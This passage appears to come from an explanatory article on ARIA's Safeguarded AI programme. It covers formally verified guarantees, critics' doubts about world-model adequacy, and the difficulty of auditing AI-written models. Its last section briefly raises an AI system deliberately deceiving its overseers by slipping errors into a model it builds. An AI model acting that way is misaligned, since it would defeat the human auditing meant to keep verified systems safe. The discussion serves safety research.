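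In November 2025 ARIA dropped the specialised machine-learning track. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He thought the agency would probably reject every team that applied, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default". Four or five leading AI models in a row had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities.

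Those measurements concerned software research and development. They are good evidence that general-purpose AI systems will write more of the models and proofs, but weaker evidence that these systems will notice a missing mechanism. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, AI agents did all the engineering but handled the open-ended research badly.

ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the track into tools for modelling and verification. In a new thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that as AI systems do more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that users have to accept without a proof, including the structure of the world model and the bounds on its parameters. Ammann wants people to audit it carefully, with tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

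The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where people designed the systems and can inspect the code. Ammann still hopes to reach climate science, epidemiology and ecology, but she notes their "uncertain causal structure". She suggests that verifiers in these fields may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could find that two parts of an epidemic model assume different populations, but not that both leave out infections in hospitals.

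### Whether an adequate model is possible

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough structure for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, which describe the world only roughly. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely. By one estimate he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

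Dickson thought that biological threats would be far harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also considered a chatbot that might spread false information. Its answers could end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller would not know which people to include.

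Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that after proving something relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. He criticised a separate proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, arguing that biologists still do not know what much of the human genome does. He would prefer researchers to examine specific threats directly.

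Ammann replied to both critics that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Similarly, she argued, a verifier could show that a virus is harmless without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but she considered that acceptable.

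This is a good answer to the complaint about computing power, because a loose model can leave out most of the detail. It is a weaker answer to the structural complaint, because loosening the limits on a variable allows more values of that variable but does not add a route to harm that the model lacks. The test is sound only if every route to harm involves a virus entering a cell in this way. Dickson had mentioned another route, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence into human cells. A verifier would have to cover that route separately, and someone would have to think of it first.

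A very loose model can cover routes that nobody has listed, but it may prove little, as when the bound for two pumps was no better than the bound for one. Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that modellers could produce models that were both sound and tight enough to be useful. Ammann expects AI assistance to make this possible in a growing number of fields.

The two sides are closer on open-ended settings than this exchange suggests. Ammann accepts that the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, or to work where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how many important problems are well enough understood and how quickly AI systems can increase that number.

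Several of the critics' other objections are not about the structure of the world model. Dickson raised the difficulty of measuring the starting state, noting that scientists had collected 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. He also asked how a buyer could know that a DNA machine matched the one described in its proof, which is a problem of inspection. Hatfield-Dodds argued that large neural networks have too many weights to verify. Ammann largely agreed, but answered that the guarantees would concern a formal model of the world, so nobody would have to verify the whole network.

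### Whether judgment concentrates on structure

The argument for focusing human judgment on structure is that the other steps are easier to automate. Software already fits the parameters, and AI systems are taking over the proofs. But data can rank only the structures that someone has proposed, and rejecting a structure does not supply a replacement. A regulator could let a program estimate the slope of the toxin's dose–response line, but someone would still need to ask whether the body repairs damage differently at low doses.

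Machines can also search for structures, as they did for the real-time epidemic forecasts. But that search relies on frequent new outcomes to score each structure, and nobody can score models on a disaster that has not happened yet.

Many engineered systems also have a settled structure. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which very rarely leaves its rails, so its safety case does not have to consider streets, fields and beaches. Engineers made the model simpler by building the rails. Software can offer a similar advantage. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. The main difficulty with such systems is often the number of parts, and better automation helps directly with that.

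Besides choosing the structure, people need judgment for tasks such as setting priors, choosing data and estimating error rates. The specification requires a different kind of judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm, and no improvement in the world model would settle the disagreement. Ammann wants the people affected by a system to help decide which risks are acceptable, which is more a moral and political decision than a scientific one.

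Some of these decisions depend on ideas about structure, such as choosing a dose that could reveal a threshold, but others do not, such as setting the acceptable number of deaths. The claim that structure needs the most judgment is therefore strongest for scientific questions where the mechanism is unsettled and nobody can test the important predictions before harm occurs.

### Proposing a structure and judging it adequate

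Judging whether a structure is adequate leaves less room for error than proposing one. An AI system that proposes structures can be wrong hundreds of times, as long as it produces one good model and something filters out the rest. An auditor has to decide whether a model leaves out anything important for a particular use, and one oversight can make the guarantee false.

Better proposers can therefore leave the auditors with more work. Suppose an AI system writes a plant model with 1,000 assumptions, ten of which are wrong, and the auditors have a 90% chance of catching each error. If they catch or miss each one independently, the chance that they catch all ten is

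0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this to about 0.90. Neither figure accounts for the flood, which is not among the 1,000 assumptions because the model leaves it out.

AI systems can help with auditing too, for example by listing events that a model does not allow for. Ammann has argued against automating the modelling completely, because the AI system's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model. An AI auditor that resembles the model's author may overlook the same things the author did, so new information about the site can help more than another auditor.
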